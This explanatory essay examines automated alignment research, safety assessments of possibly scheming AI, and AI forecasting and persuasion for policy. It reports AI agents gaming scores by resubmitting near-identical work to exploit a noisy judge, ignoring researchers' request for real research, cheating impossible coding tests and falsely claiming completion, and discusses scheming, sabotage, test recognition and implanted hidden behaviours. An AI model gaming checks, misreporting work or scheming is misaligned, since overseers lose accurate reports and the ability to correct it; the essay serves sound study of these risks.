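The two studies show that when people supply a good measure of success, AI agents can find methods that raise it quickly and cheaply. They also show that the value of those methods depends heavily on the measure. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap there, but it barely improved the result on a second prompt injection benchmark and worsened it on a third. If the researchers had looked only at the first benchmark, they would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

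In a larger experiment, a safety score alone would have rewarded agents for making a model less useful. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers had decided in advance to reject any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. They rejected the method with the highest safety score, 48 points, for this reason, and the best method that passed scored 22. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 had this fault.

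Refusing too much is a well-known fault in chatbots, so the researchers could plan for it, but a new kind of system may have faults that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to work on if a failure is so rare or recent that no benchmark exists. They also warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. An agent that needs a week to test one idea can't try 150 of them, so alignment research could fall behind work on capabilities, where results are easier to get.

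Anthropic has released the code for both studies. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has run similar teams of four to six Claude agents on its own tasks, and describes three of them in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. These experiments don't confirm or refute Anthropic's figures, but the agents behaved in similar ways. On one task, the score rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but closer inspection showed that one agent had submitted more than ten near-copies of the same work to exploit random variation in the scoring.

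In the most successful of the three runs, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. Their first attempts already got the top score, so the measure could no longer show improvement. The agents then made up harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. Arcadia Impact repeated the run and saw much the same thing. It explains that agents who could not raise their score were free to pursue what the researchers actually wanted. Two runs of one task are weak evidence for that explanation, but they suggest that agents can sometimes help to improve a measure as well as exploit it.

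The last task had no clear measure of success. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied at random, so they kept submitting the same text until it got a high score. The researchers then asked for real research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to raise the score. Much alignment research is more like this task than like Anthropic's benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents' errors in such work will be harder to spot than people's.

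## Judging from AI-produced research whether the next AI is safe

Anthropic's agents worked on known faults, using tests that people had chosen. AI companies hope to give AI systems the much larger job of working out how to align AI more capable than people. A company that did this would also rely on AI-produced research to decide whether its next system was safe to use. It would have to accept or reject a safety assessment that it could fully test only by using the system.

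### Leike's plan and the Superalignment team

In 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that people might not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves if they could build an AI that was trustworthy enough to do alignment research and skilled enough at it to help align more capable systems. He called this a minimum viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The AI wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once.

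The plan depends on people recognising good research that they didn't produce. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Christiano defended the same claim against Yudkowsky. Leike also argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with an AI's help, they will have the same trouble with proposals from other people.

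OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast scale. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team intended to align its first automated researcher in three steps:

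1. Train it with the help of other AI systems, which would assist people in judging difficult work, and study how its training carried over to tasks that people couldn't supervise.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and confirm that these techniques detected them.

A footnote added that solving the problem included convincing other researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had been solved.

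In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. The experiments introduced a measure called "performance gap recovered", which Anthropic's agents later worked to raise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about 25 people moved to other jobs in the company. Half a dozen sources told him that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said OpenAI had never explained whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

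Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said its research teams would take over the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). These events are poor evidence about whether Leike's plan can work, because OpenAI closed the team before it had built the automated researcher.

### Research people can test and research they can only discuss

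Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives a qualified defence of the plan. He argues that an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since the superintelligence could do that research too. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could therefore build the automated researcher first, and this would probably be quicker. Speed matters to him because AI may soon accelerate its own development, and if safety research still depended on a few people then, they might not have enough time. He lists shortages of time, staff and computing power among the main ways the plan could fail, and Kahn's sources describe a team that was short of computing power from early on.

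People can evaluate research by examining the output or the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its equations, or by finding out who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could invent one more easily.

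This distinction weakens Leike's argument that people who can't judge an AI's proposals can't judge human ones either. People usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but they may have no such evidence about an AI. They could reasonably trust a human proposal and doubt an identical one from an AI. Carlsmith suggests getting evidence about the process by studying how an AI behaves across a very wide range of situations and examining its internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do.

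How much people need this evidence depends on how well they can check the research itself. Carlsmith describes three kinds of research:

- In "number go up" research, the aim is to improve a clear measure, as Anthropic's agents did.
- In normal science, researchers also have to interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments or with mathematics. For example, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned in other ways, and others could test explanations of why.
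- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about the answer. This includes much of philosophy and long-range forecasting. In alignment, it includes overall strategies and ideas about dangers that nobody can yet test.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it, not by how much thought it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries.

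He therefore proposes automating empirical research first and using a great deal of it to learn how people can judge conceptual research. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then use the AI to try to reach the same results, and researchers would compare their answers with the real ones to see how well the method of checking worked. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed them could find them with an AI's help. For forecasting, they could ask about events after the AI's training data ends, or about the future of a simulated society.

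These experiments would be valuable, and some are possible now. But they all use questions whose answers somebody knows or can find by running a simulation. It is a conceptual question whether a method that works on those questions also works on the ones nobody can answer.

Conceptual mistakes can also affect ordinary experiments. Two methods of measuring how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger might give results of about one and ten milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would give the same two figures, because one method actually measures how quickly the messenger leaves the gap between the cells. People can test this explanation if an AI suggests it, but they have no comparable test for an AI's report that a study contains no such confusion.

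Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems when they automate biology or AI development, and so have a commercial reason to solve them. But he cautions that a company that wrongly declares an AI safe might not be able to try again, as it could after a failed training run. He adds that companies might automate AI development long before they learn to evaluate less measurable work.

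He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the automated researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. But he accepts that judging its safety is partly conceptual, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

### The overall safety assessment

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that judging from AI-produced research whether the next AI is safe could go badly wrong. The researchers use the term "overall safety assessment" for an estimate of the probability that the next AI is scheming, meaning that it is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They and Carlsmith also warn that AI systems could deliberately sabotage the research, which would make every check harder.

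In the plan they examine, people and the current AI together study how to align its successor. If the resulting assessment shows a low enough risk, the company puts the successor to work, including on research into the AI after it. As the systems improve, people delegate more of the research to them. The hope is that each AI will be close enough in ability to its successor to help align it.

An assessment has to be both reassuring and well calibrated. Of the systems given a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should be scheming. The risk of at least one error would also grow with each generation. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a scheming AI, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 18%.

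The institute's researchers call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks cause no difficulty. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down a rule for it. The tasks that worry the researchers are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Three of them matter especially for a safety assessment:

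- Researchers can't safely observe what a powerful AI would do if it had the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to judge how much tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models reveal about it.
- They have to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.
- They have to decide which lines of research deserve more work and whether they have left something important out.

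People do much of this work today. The paper suggests that companies may do some of it implicitly by surveying their staff, and cites a survey of Anthropic's employees in the published report on Claude Opus 4.6. But AI systems already make many small judgements inside tasks that look clear-cut. An agent told to look for dangerous behaviour in a model chooses which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to describe what happened. Later, AI systems might invent the measures and write the assessments, while people would act more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders.

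Scientists have often been wrong and recovered. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. A company that wrongly judged a powerful AI to be safe couldn't count on recovering, because, as Bostrom argued about existential risks in general, there is no opportunity to learn from errors.

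### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human research also contains errors, and so would a safety assessment written without AI, but the paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find.

Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes errors people notice more effectively than errors they miss. An invented example shows how this could make reviewed research worse. If reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, a human draft with eight obvious errors and two subtle ones would have about 2.4 errors left after review. An AI draft with half as many errors, all five of them subtle, would have four left.

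AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer might notice that name. But language models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test written by an AI might be recognisable as a test from details that no human reviewer would think to check.

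A third reason is that AI research may be more uniform. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may share the same blind spots, whereas human researchers differ in education and experience. Anthropic's agents did tend to converge on similar methods.

Reviewers with thousands of AI-produced papers to read would have to hurry, and they would find it harder to work out which results depended on one another. A solution for superintelligence might also use concepts that people can't follow at all, and then no amount of reviewing time would be enough.

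The paper reports no experiment comparing how many errors survive review in human and AI research. It cites company tests of two AI models from spring 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. These results show that AI systems can misrepresent their work, but the testers caught them. The claim that reviewers will miss more errors in harder research remains a plausible prediction.

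Such an error would do more damage in a measure of success. If a future agent invents a flawed measure and nobody notices, every later study that relies on that measure will have the same flaw.

### Ten correct papers and a wrong conclusion

Even if reviewers caught every error, the assessment could still be wrong. Suppose an AI produces ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming and each correctly stating how uncertain its result is. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, their conclusions could all be wrong for the same reason.

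A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose readers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the new AI is scheming. They then read ten papers, each reporting a test that an AI always passes if it isn't scheming and passes half the time if it is. The new AI passes all ten tests.

If the tests are independent, a scheming AI would pass all ten with a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Since scheming and not scheming started out equally likely, the chance that the AI is scheming is now

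(1/1,024) / (1/1,024 + 1) = 1/1,025,

or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, even a scheming AI passes every test. The probability that a scheming AI passes all *n* tests is then

*L* = 0.9 × (1/2)^*n* + 0.1,

and the chance that the AI is scheming is *L* / (*L* + 1). For ten tests, *L* is about 0.101 and the chance of scheming is about 9%, roughly ninety times the first answer. More tests of the same kind hardly help:

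| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

Passing a thousand tests would still leave the risk at about 9.1%. Examining the assumption would help much more. If further research cut the chance that it was false from 10% to 1%, passing the ten tests would leave a risk of about 1.1%. Basing the tests on different assumptions would also help. If five tests relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the risk would be about 1.6%.

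These remedies work only if someone knows about the shared assumption. A team that had never thought of it would use the first calculation and report 0.1%. Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They bundled thousands of mortgages and estimated how likely the borrowers were to default at the same time, using data from years when house prices had mostly risen. When prices fell across the United States, far more borrowers defaulted together than the banks had expected.

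Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the problem either. When two coins are tossed, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, or whether the two will match, but knowing both is enough to tell whether they match. Three or more papers can depend on one another in the same way, even if no two of them seem related. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new AI became able to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

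A company could simplify the calculation by basing its assessment on a few key papers. But if an AI chose those papers, people would have to trust its judgement about which ones mattered. The paper suggests instead that an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture the same findings. A second AI would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and the developers would reward the first AI when the predictions were accurate. People could read the shorter collection more carefully. However, if the original research shared a false assumption, a faithful replacement could easily repeat it.

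### Training on easier tasks

Since people can't reliably grade the hardest research tasks, developers could train an AI on similar tasks that they can grade and hope that its skill carries over. The institute's researchers give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. People can't grade such a design with confidence, so they could instead train the AI to predict how models will score on existing honesty tests, which is easy to grade. An AI that learned to make these predictions might learn what makes models honest or dishonest, and so design better experiments.

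It might also learn only what makes models score well on those tests. If the tests counted a misleading but literally true answer as honest, an AI could predict every score correctly without learning anything about misleading answers. To check whether it had learned the right lesson, people would have to grade its experiments, which they already couldn't do.

Carlsmith suggests getting evidence from tasks of increasing difficulty. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some reason to trust it at level 3. The method is more convincing if the levels differ only in difficulty. Judging whether an AI is scheming is also a different kind of task from solving physics problems with known answers.

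*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also considers the hope that training on more tasks with checkable answers will eventually improve an AI's judgement in general. Language models have become good at writing, which has no simple right answer, but this is weak evidence about tasks on which people's feedback is unreliable. According to the paper, people can judge writing fairly well, so developers could train models on their feedback.

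### Dividing the assessment into smaller questions

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Many of them, including debate between AI systems, break a hard question into easier ones. For example, people judging a safety assessment might ask whether the code for each experiment is correct, whether the results support its conclusion, and how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new AI.

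Experts may still disagree about that last question, and a wrong answer could invalidate the assessment. Breaking up the problem helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge correctly than the original one, but according to the paper, nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research. Carlsmith similarly thinks that a huge team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if each of them received only a small part of it. But he adds that at first people would only have to evaluate research as good as that of the best human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating superhuman research.

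The answers also have to be combined. This is simple for a logical argument, because if every step is valid and the premises are true, the conclusion is true. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and how to combine them depends on the connections between them. In the example of the ten tests, reviewers could judge every paper correctly and still report a risk of 0.1% instead of 9%. The institute's researchers say that no existing method of scalable oversight handles this satisfactorily. They mention the diagrams engineers already use in safety work to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these can include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

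They propose testing new methods on tasks that only experts can judge, and on finished research too recent to be in an AI's training data. Kirgis and colleagues similarly gave agents questions from unpublished papers. Such tests could show whether a method brings non-experts closer to the right answer, but they can't directly show whether it would help when even the experts were wrong.

### Trusting AI research less

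One objection to the institute's argument is that people would know AI research contained mistakes, even if they couldn't find them, and would give it less weight. The main harm would then be wasted effort. A company might have millions of AI papers that were no more useful to it than thousands of human ones, but it wouldn't necessarily be overconfident.

This is a good objection if people discount the research as a whole, but discounting each paper separately is much less safe. Suppose cautious readers of the ten papers assume that a scheming AI would pass each test 80% of the time instead of 50%. They calculate a 9.7% chance of scheming, close to the correct 9.2%. But if they apply the same discount to thirty papers that share the assumption, they get about 0.1%, while the correct figure is still about 9%. An AI could write the extra twenty papers quickly, so a discount that works for a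 small collection could soon fail.

Another reply comes from engineers who test machines such as self-driving cars. They can measure how many of the relevant situations a test has covered, and they have methods for finding situations that nobody had listed. These methods could make the vague question of whether an AI behaves well partly measurable. They can't show that the list is complete, and they work poorly if an AI behaves differently when it recognises a test.

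Chen and colleagues respond to the institute's argument by giving their agents only failures that benchmarks can measure, which leaves the overall judgement to people. Some more ambitious supporters of automated research want AI systems to develop a new theory of how minds and goals work that people could use to tell which designs are safe, instead of testing each new AI and adding up the results. A good theory could reveal which assumptions the tests shared. But until it made predictions that people could test on existing systems, it would be conceptual research, the kind that Carlsmith thinks people are worst at judging.

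## AI advice on strategy and policy

An AI could help governments and companies make policy decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty on AI chips or when to close schools in a pandemic, by proposing a policy or comparing the options. Unlike a safety assessment, these decisions concern more than a single AI system. No benchmark measures the quality of such advice.

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people worried about existential risk should speed up the AI tools that would help most against it. They sort these tools into three groups:

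- Tools for understanding help people see a danger coming and work out what to do. They include AI forecasters, fact-checkers and systems that help with philosophy.
- Tools for coordination help people with different interests reach agreements and keep to them.
- Tools for particular risks include automated alignment research, better computer security, and systems that screen DNA orders or detect an outbreak early.

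In a conversation with Vaintrob on Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse imagined a government early in the COVID pandemic asking a trusted AI adviser what to do and receiving a well-evidenced report that stressed ventilation. Vaintrob thought that even advisers loyal to rival parties could improve policy a great deal, since no party wants its voters to die.

She described giving each party in a negotiation an AI delegate briefed on what the party wants and is willing to reveal. The delegates would search a huge number of possible deals and return a promising one for people to accept or reject. Human negotiators usually manage only a few rounds because each new proposal takes so much time. An AI could also inspect a data centre, report only whether the owner was keeping an agreement, and then lose its memory of everything else.

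Each party can judge whether it likes a deal, but a treaty could satisfy every government without reducing the danger. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, make threats more credible, or commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

### Whether to build the tools early

Companies will build many of these tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that the most profitable tools could be brought forward by weeks or months, and tools that earn little or that few people have thought of by perhaps years. They don't expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. A few months could matter if a protective tool then arrives before the danger. For example, if AI systems become able to design dangerous viruses in March and reliable DNA screening is due in June, bringing the screening forward by four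 months would put it in place before the viruses can be designed.

"AI Tools for Existential Security" suggests speeding up useful AI applications by collecting training data, writing tests for the tasks, building software around existing models, and persuading companies and governments to devote computing power to them. Sometimes the only obstacle to using a tool is a poor interface or a lack of privacy. A small group can do much of this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may take wide agreement. The paper suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should have focused on this work in 2025, and that more than half might reasonably do so later.

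Moorhouse objected that someone who funds a forecasting company may only displace another investor, and that the next general model may outperform whatever the company builds. Vaintrob accepted that both effects limit the possible gains. But she argued that the market undersupplies tools for public goods and for users with little money, such as policymakers, and that a temporary lead could be valuable at a critical time.

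AI forecasting now gives a rough idea of how long such a lead lasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an article on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasters. Moorhouse was right that the lead is short, but an entire crisis could happen within six months.

One reader of the paper thought 5% of the field would be a better share than 30%. He argued that politicians and business leaders would pay for good forecasting and negotiation tools, so the neglected work was automating research on AI safety and strategy. Vaintrob worried most about adoption, since a tool that grades pundits' predictions does little good if nobody looks at the grades.

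### Tools built since

Working versions of two kinds of tool on the list now exist. Anthropic's agents automate part of alignment research, and several companies sell AI forecasts. One of these companies, Britain's Mantic, has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

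Most published examples of AI assessing a plan are small. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking a forecaster built by the company FutureSearch about a philanthropic project to end colds and similar infections, specifically how likely Americans were to have half as many by 2040. After five minutes, the system put the chance at 7% and listed the obstacles, including more than 200 cold-causing viruses and the lack of routine national figures on colds. This criticism is useful, but nobody can score the forecast for years, and a donor deciding whether to fund the project would also need to know the chance without it.

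Alexander would like to use AI forecasters to identify the strategies most likely to reduce existential risk, but he doubts he could trust their answers. There is little direct evidence about this use, so the best available guide is how well forecasting can check policies in general.

### Checking a policy with forecasts

To check a policy by forecasting, people ask for the chance of a bad outcome twice, once with the policy and once without it. The effect of the policy is

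P(catastrophe | do(policy)) − P(catastrophe | do(no policy)).

The "do" means that somebody imposes the policy and changes nothing else. An ordinary conditional forecast, without the "do", gives the chance of catastrophe in futures where governments happen to adopt the policy. The two forecasts can differ sharply because governments often adopt a policy in response to danger.

Take 1,000 equally likely futures, with invented figures. An alarming AI accident happens in 200 of them, and governments then sign a safety treaty in 160. In the 800 calm futures, they sign it in only 80. The treaty halves the risk of catastrophe in both situations:

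| Situation | Futures with treaty | Catastrophes | Futures without treaty | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 160 | 32 (20%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Calm | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| All | 240 | 34 (14.2%) | 760 | 52 (6.8%) |

A forecaster who reported a 14.2% risk of catastrophe with the treaty and 6.8% without it would be perfectly accurate, but a government that took the difference as the treaty's effect would reject a treaty that halves the risk. Across all 1,000 futures, there would be 80 + 40 = 120 catastrophes if governments never signed it and 40 + 20 = 60 if they always did, so the treaty cuts the risk from 12% to 6%.

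The calculation is correct because it treats accidents and calm separately, then weights each by how common it is. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but an AI could handle them at a higher cost. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works. A circumstance that nobody thinks to include can still distort the result. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

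Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because a country either signs a treaty or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) addresses this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. The researchers copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the game continue. They then score forecasts about that change against what happens in the changed game. They call their causal results a demonstration. Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, which makes the game much simpler than diplomacy, but an AI that couldn't tell cause from coincidence even there would be a poor adviser on a treaty.

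### How AI forecasters compare with people

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and might stay ahead until mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

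The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best human forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results to exhibition matches. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's main benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. In July, the institute argued in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up with them.

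Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in how the comparison turns out, but relying on one old exercise does weaken the comparison.

Dominus (2026) points to a different weakness. Some ForecastBench questions include a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, so a forecaster can do well by repeating the price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 scored worse on these questions than the price they received, and none beat it by more than luck could explain among so many entrants. Someone who asks an AI about a new plan to prevent catastrophe will rarely have a market price to give it.

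AI makes forecasting much cheaper and faster. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, according to Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government could buy forecasts for a hundred versions of a treaty and have its experts study the few that looked best.

### From months to rare events

The cup tests forecasts over about four months. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives reasons to expect forecasters to do worse over longer periods. Forecasters improve by making many predictions and seeing the results, which takes too long if each question runs for decades. Short questions may also teach them bad habits, such as expecting things to change slowly,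 which is a good rule for the next month but may be a bad one for the next twenty years.

Forecasts about AI itself have often been too cautious. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This miss proves little alone, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and he worries that the same fault would affect their advice on AI policy.

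Rare events have so little effect on a forecaster's score that a contest may not reveal who judges them well. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens their score by 0.01. Saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% worsens it by only 0.00008, even though it understates the danger tenfold. A forecaster could make that mistake on every rare disaster and still win a contest made up mostly of ordinary questions.

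Lee and colleagues also found that forecasts were less accurate for more distant events. Across nine language models, the average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead in Freeciv and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. They also cite a related analysis in which a model forecast how much money a civilisation would have. The model estimated a level that the treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, but in the most distant forecasts the treasury fell below that level about half the time. Newer systems may do better, but this kind of error is especially dangerous for existential risk because it makes bad outcomes look much less likely than they are.

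Human forecasters haven't solved the problem either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate long-term risks to humanity. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Their record therefore gives little reason to prefer either estimate of extinction.

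Short-term questions can help somewhat if their answers would change people's long-term estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to develop conditional questions about risks from advanced AI. For a treaty on AI chips, one such question might be whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre in their first exercise. People could score an AI's forecast on that within months, but they would still have to judge how much successful inspections reduced the risk of catastrophe.

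### When the proposer also argues for its proposal

An AI that writes a policy can also argue for it and answer an official's doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are in written conversations, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The researchers assigned each person at random to a human or an AI persuader and didn't say which it was. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. AI was more persuasive than every group of people:

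| Human persuaders | Points they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the ten positions, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still shifted it by 4.1 points more.

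When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Without the limit, it normally replied within a second, in about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little sense of when a persuader's claims were false, as the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

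In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

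None of this shows that an AI could persuade a government to adopt a bad plan. Unlike online volunteers, officials can take weeks to decide and can consult colleagues. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who were fairly knowledgeable about the issue, though it was still 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among less knowledgeable people. But the AI argued for whatever position it was given, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. If an official approves a proposal after a long conversation with the AI that wrote it, the approval is therefore weak evidence that the proposal is good.

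The experiments suggest some precautions. Officials could read a short version of the proposal without talking to the AI that wrote it, and have someone else check the factual claims. They could also hear a second AI argue the other side. Waiting five months would let some of the first AI's influence fade, but a government facing a pandemic can't wait that long.

### Questions of value

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle every choice. A plan might cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points but use money that would otherwise save 10 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the plan would save 8 million on average, so it seems worse than the alternative. If future generations count as well, it could be far better. Philosophers disagree about how much future generations should count, and no experiment can resolve that disagreement.

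Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include philosophy among the tools for understanding because they think AI could help people avoid subtle but catastrophic moral errors. The difficulty is knowing whether its answers are right. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has written for many years about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. In a 2013 essay, *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, he described three ways to build an AI that gets philosophy right:

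1. People solve the relevant philosophical problems first and give the AI the answers.
2. The AI relies on human philosophers' minds, without its developers understanding how philosophy works.
3. People understand philosophy well enough to program the process itself.

The first approach requires settling arguments that have lasted for centuries, and nobody yet knows how to do the third. Current language models are closest to the second, since they learn from human writing and human approval, so they may learn philosophers' mistakes along with their skills. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) compares philosophy to a debate that may never end. If a new argument can always overturn the current answer, people can't be sure that an AI's answer is final.

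In 2024, Dai also compared philosophy done by AI to the hands drawn by image generators of the time, which often had too many fingers even when the rest of the picture looked right. Extra fingers are easy to spot, but few people would notice a similar mistake in an argument about future generations.

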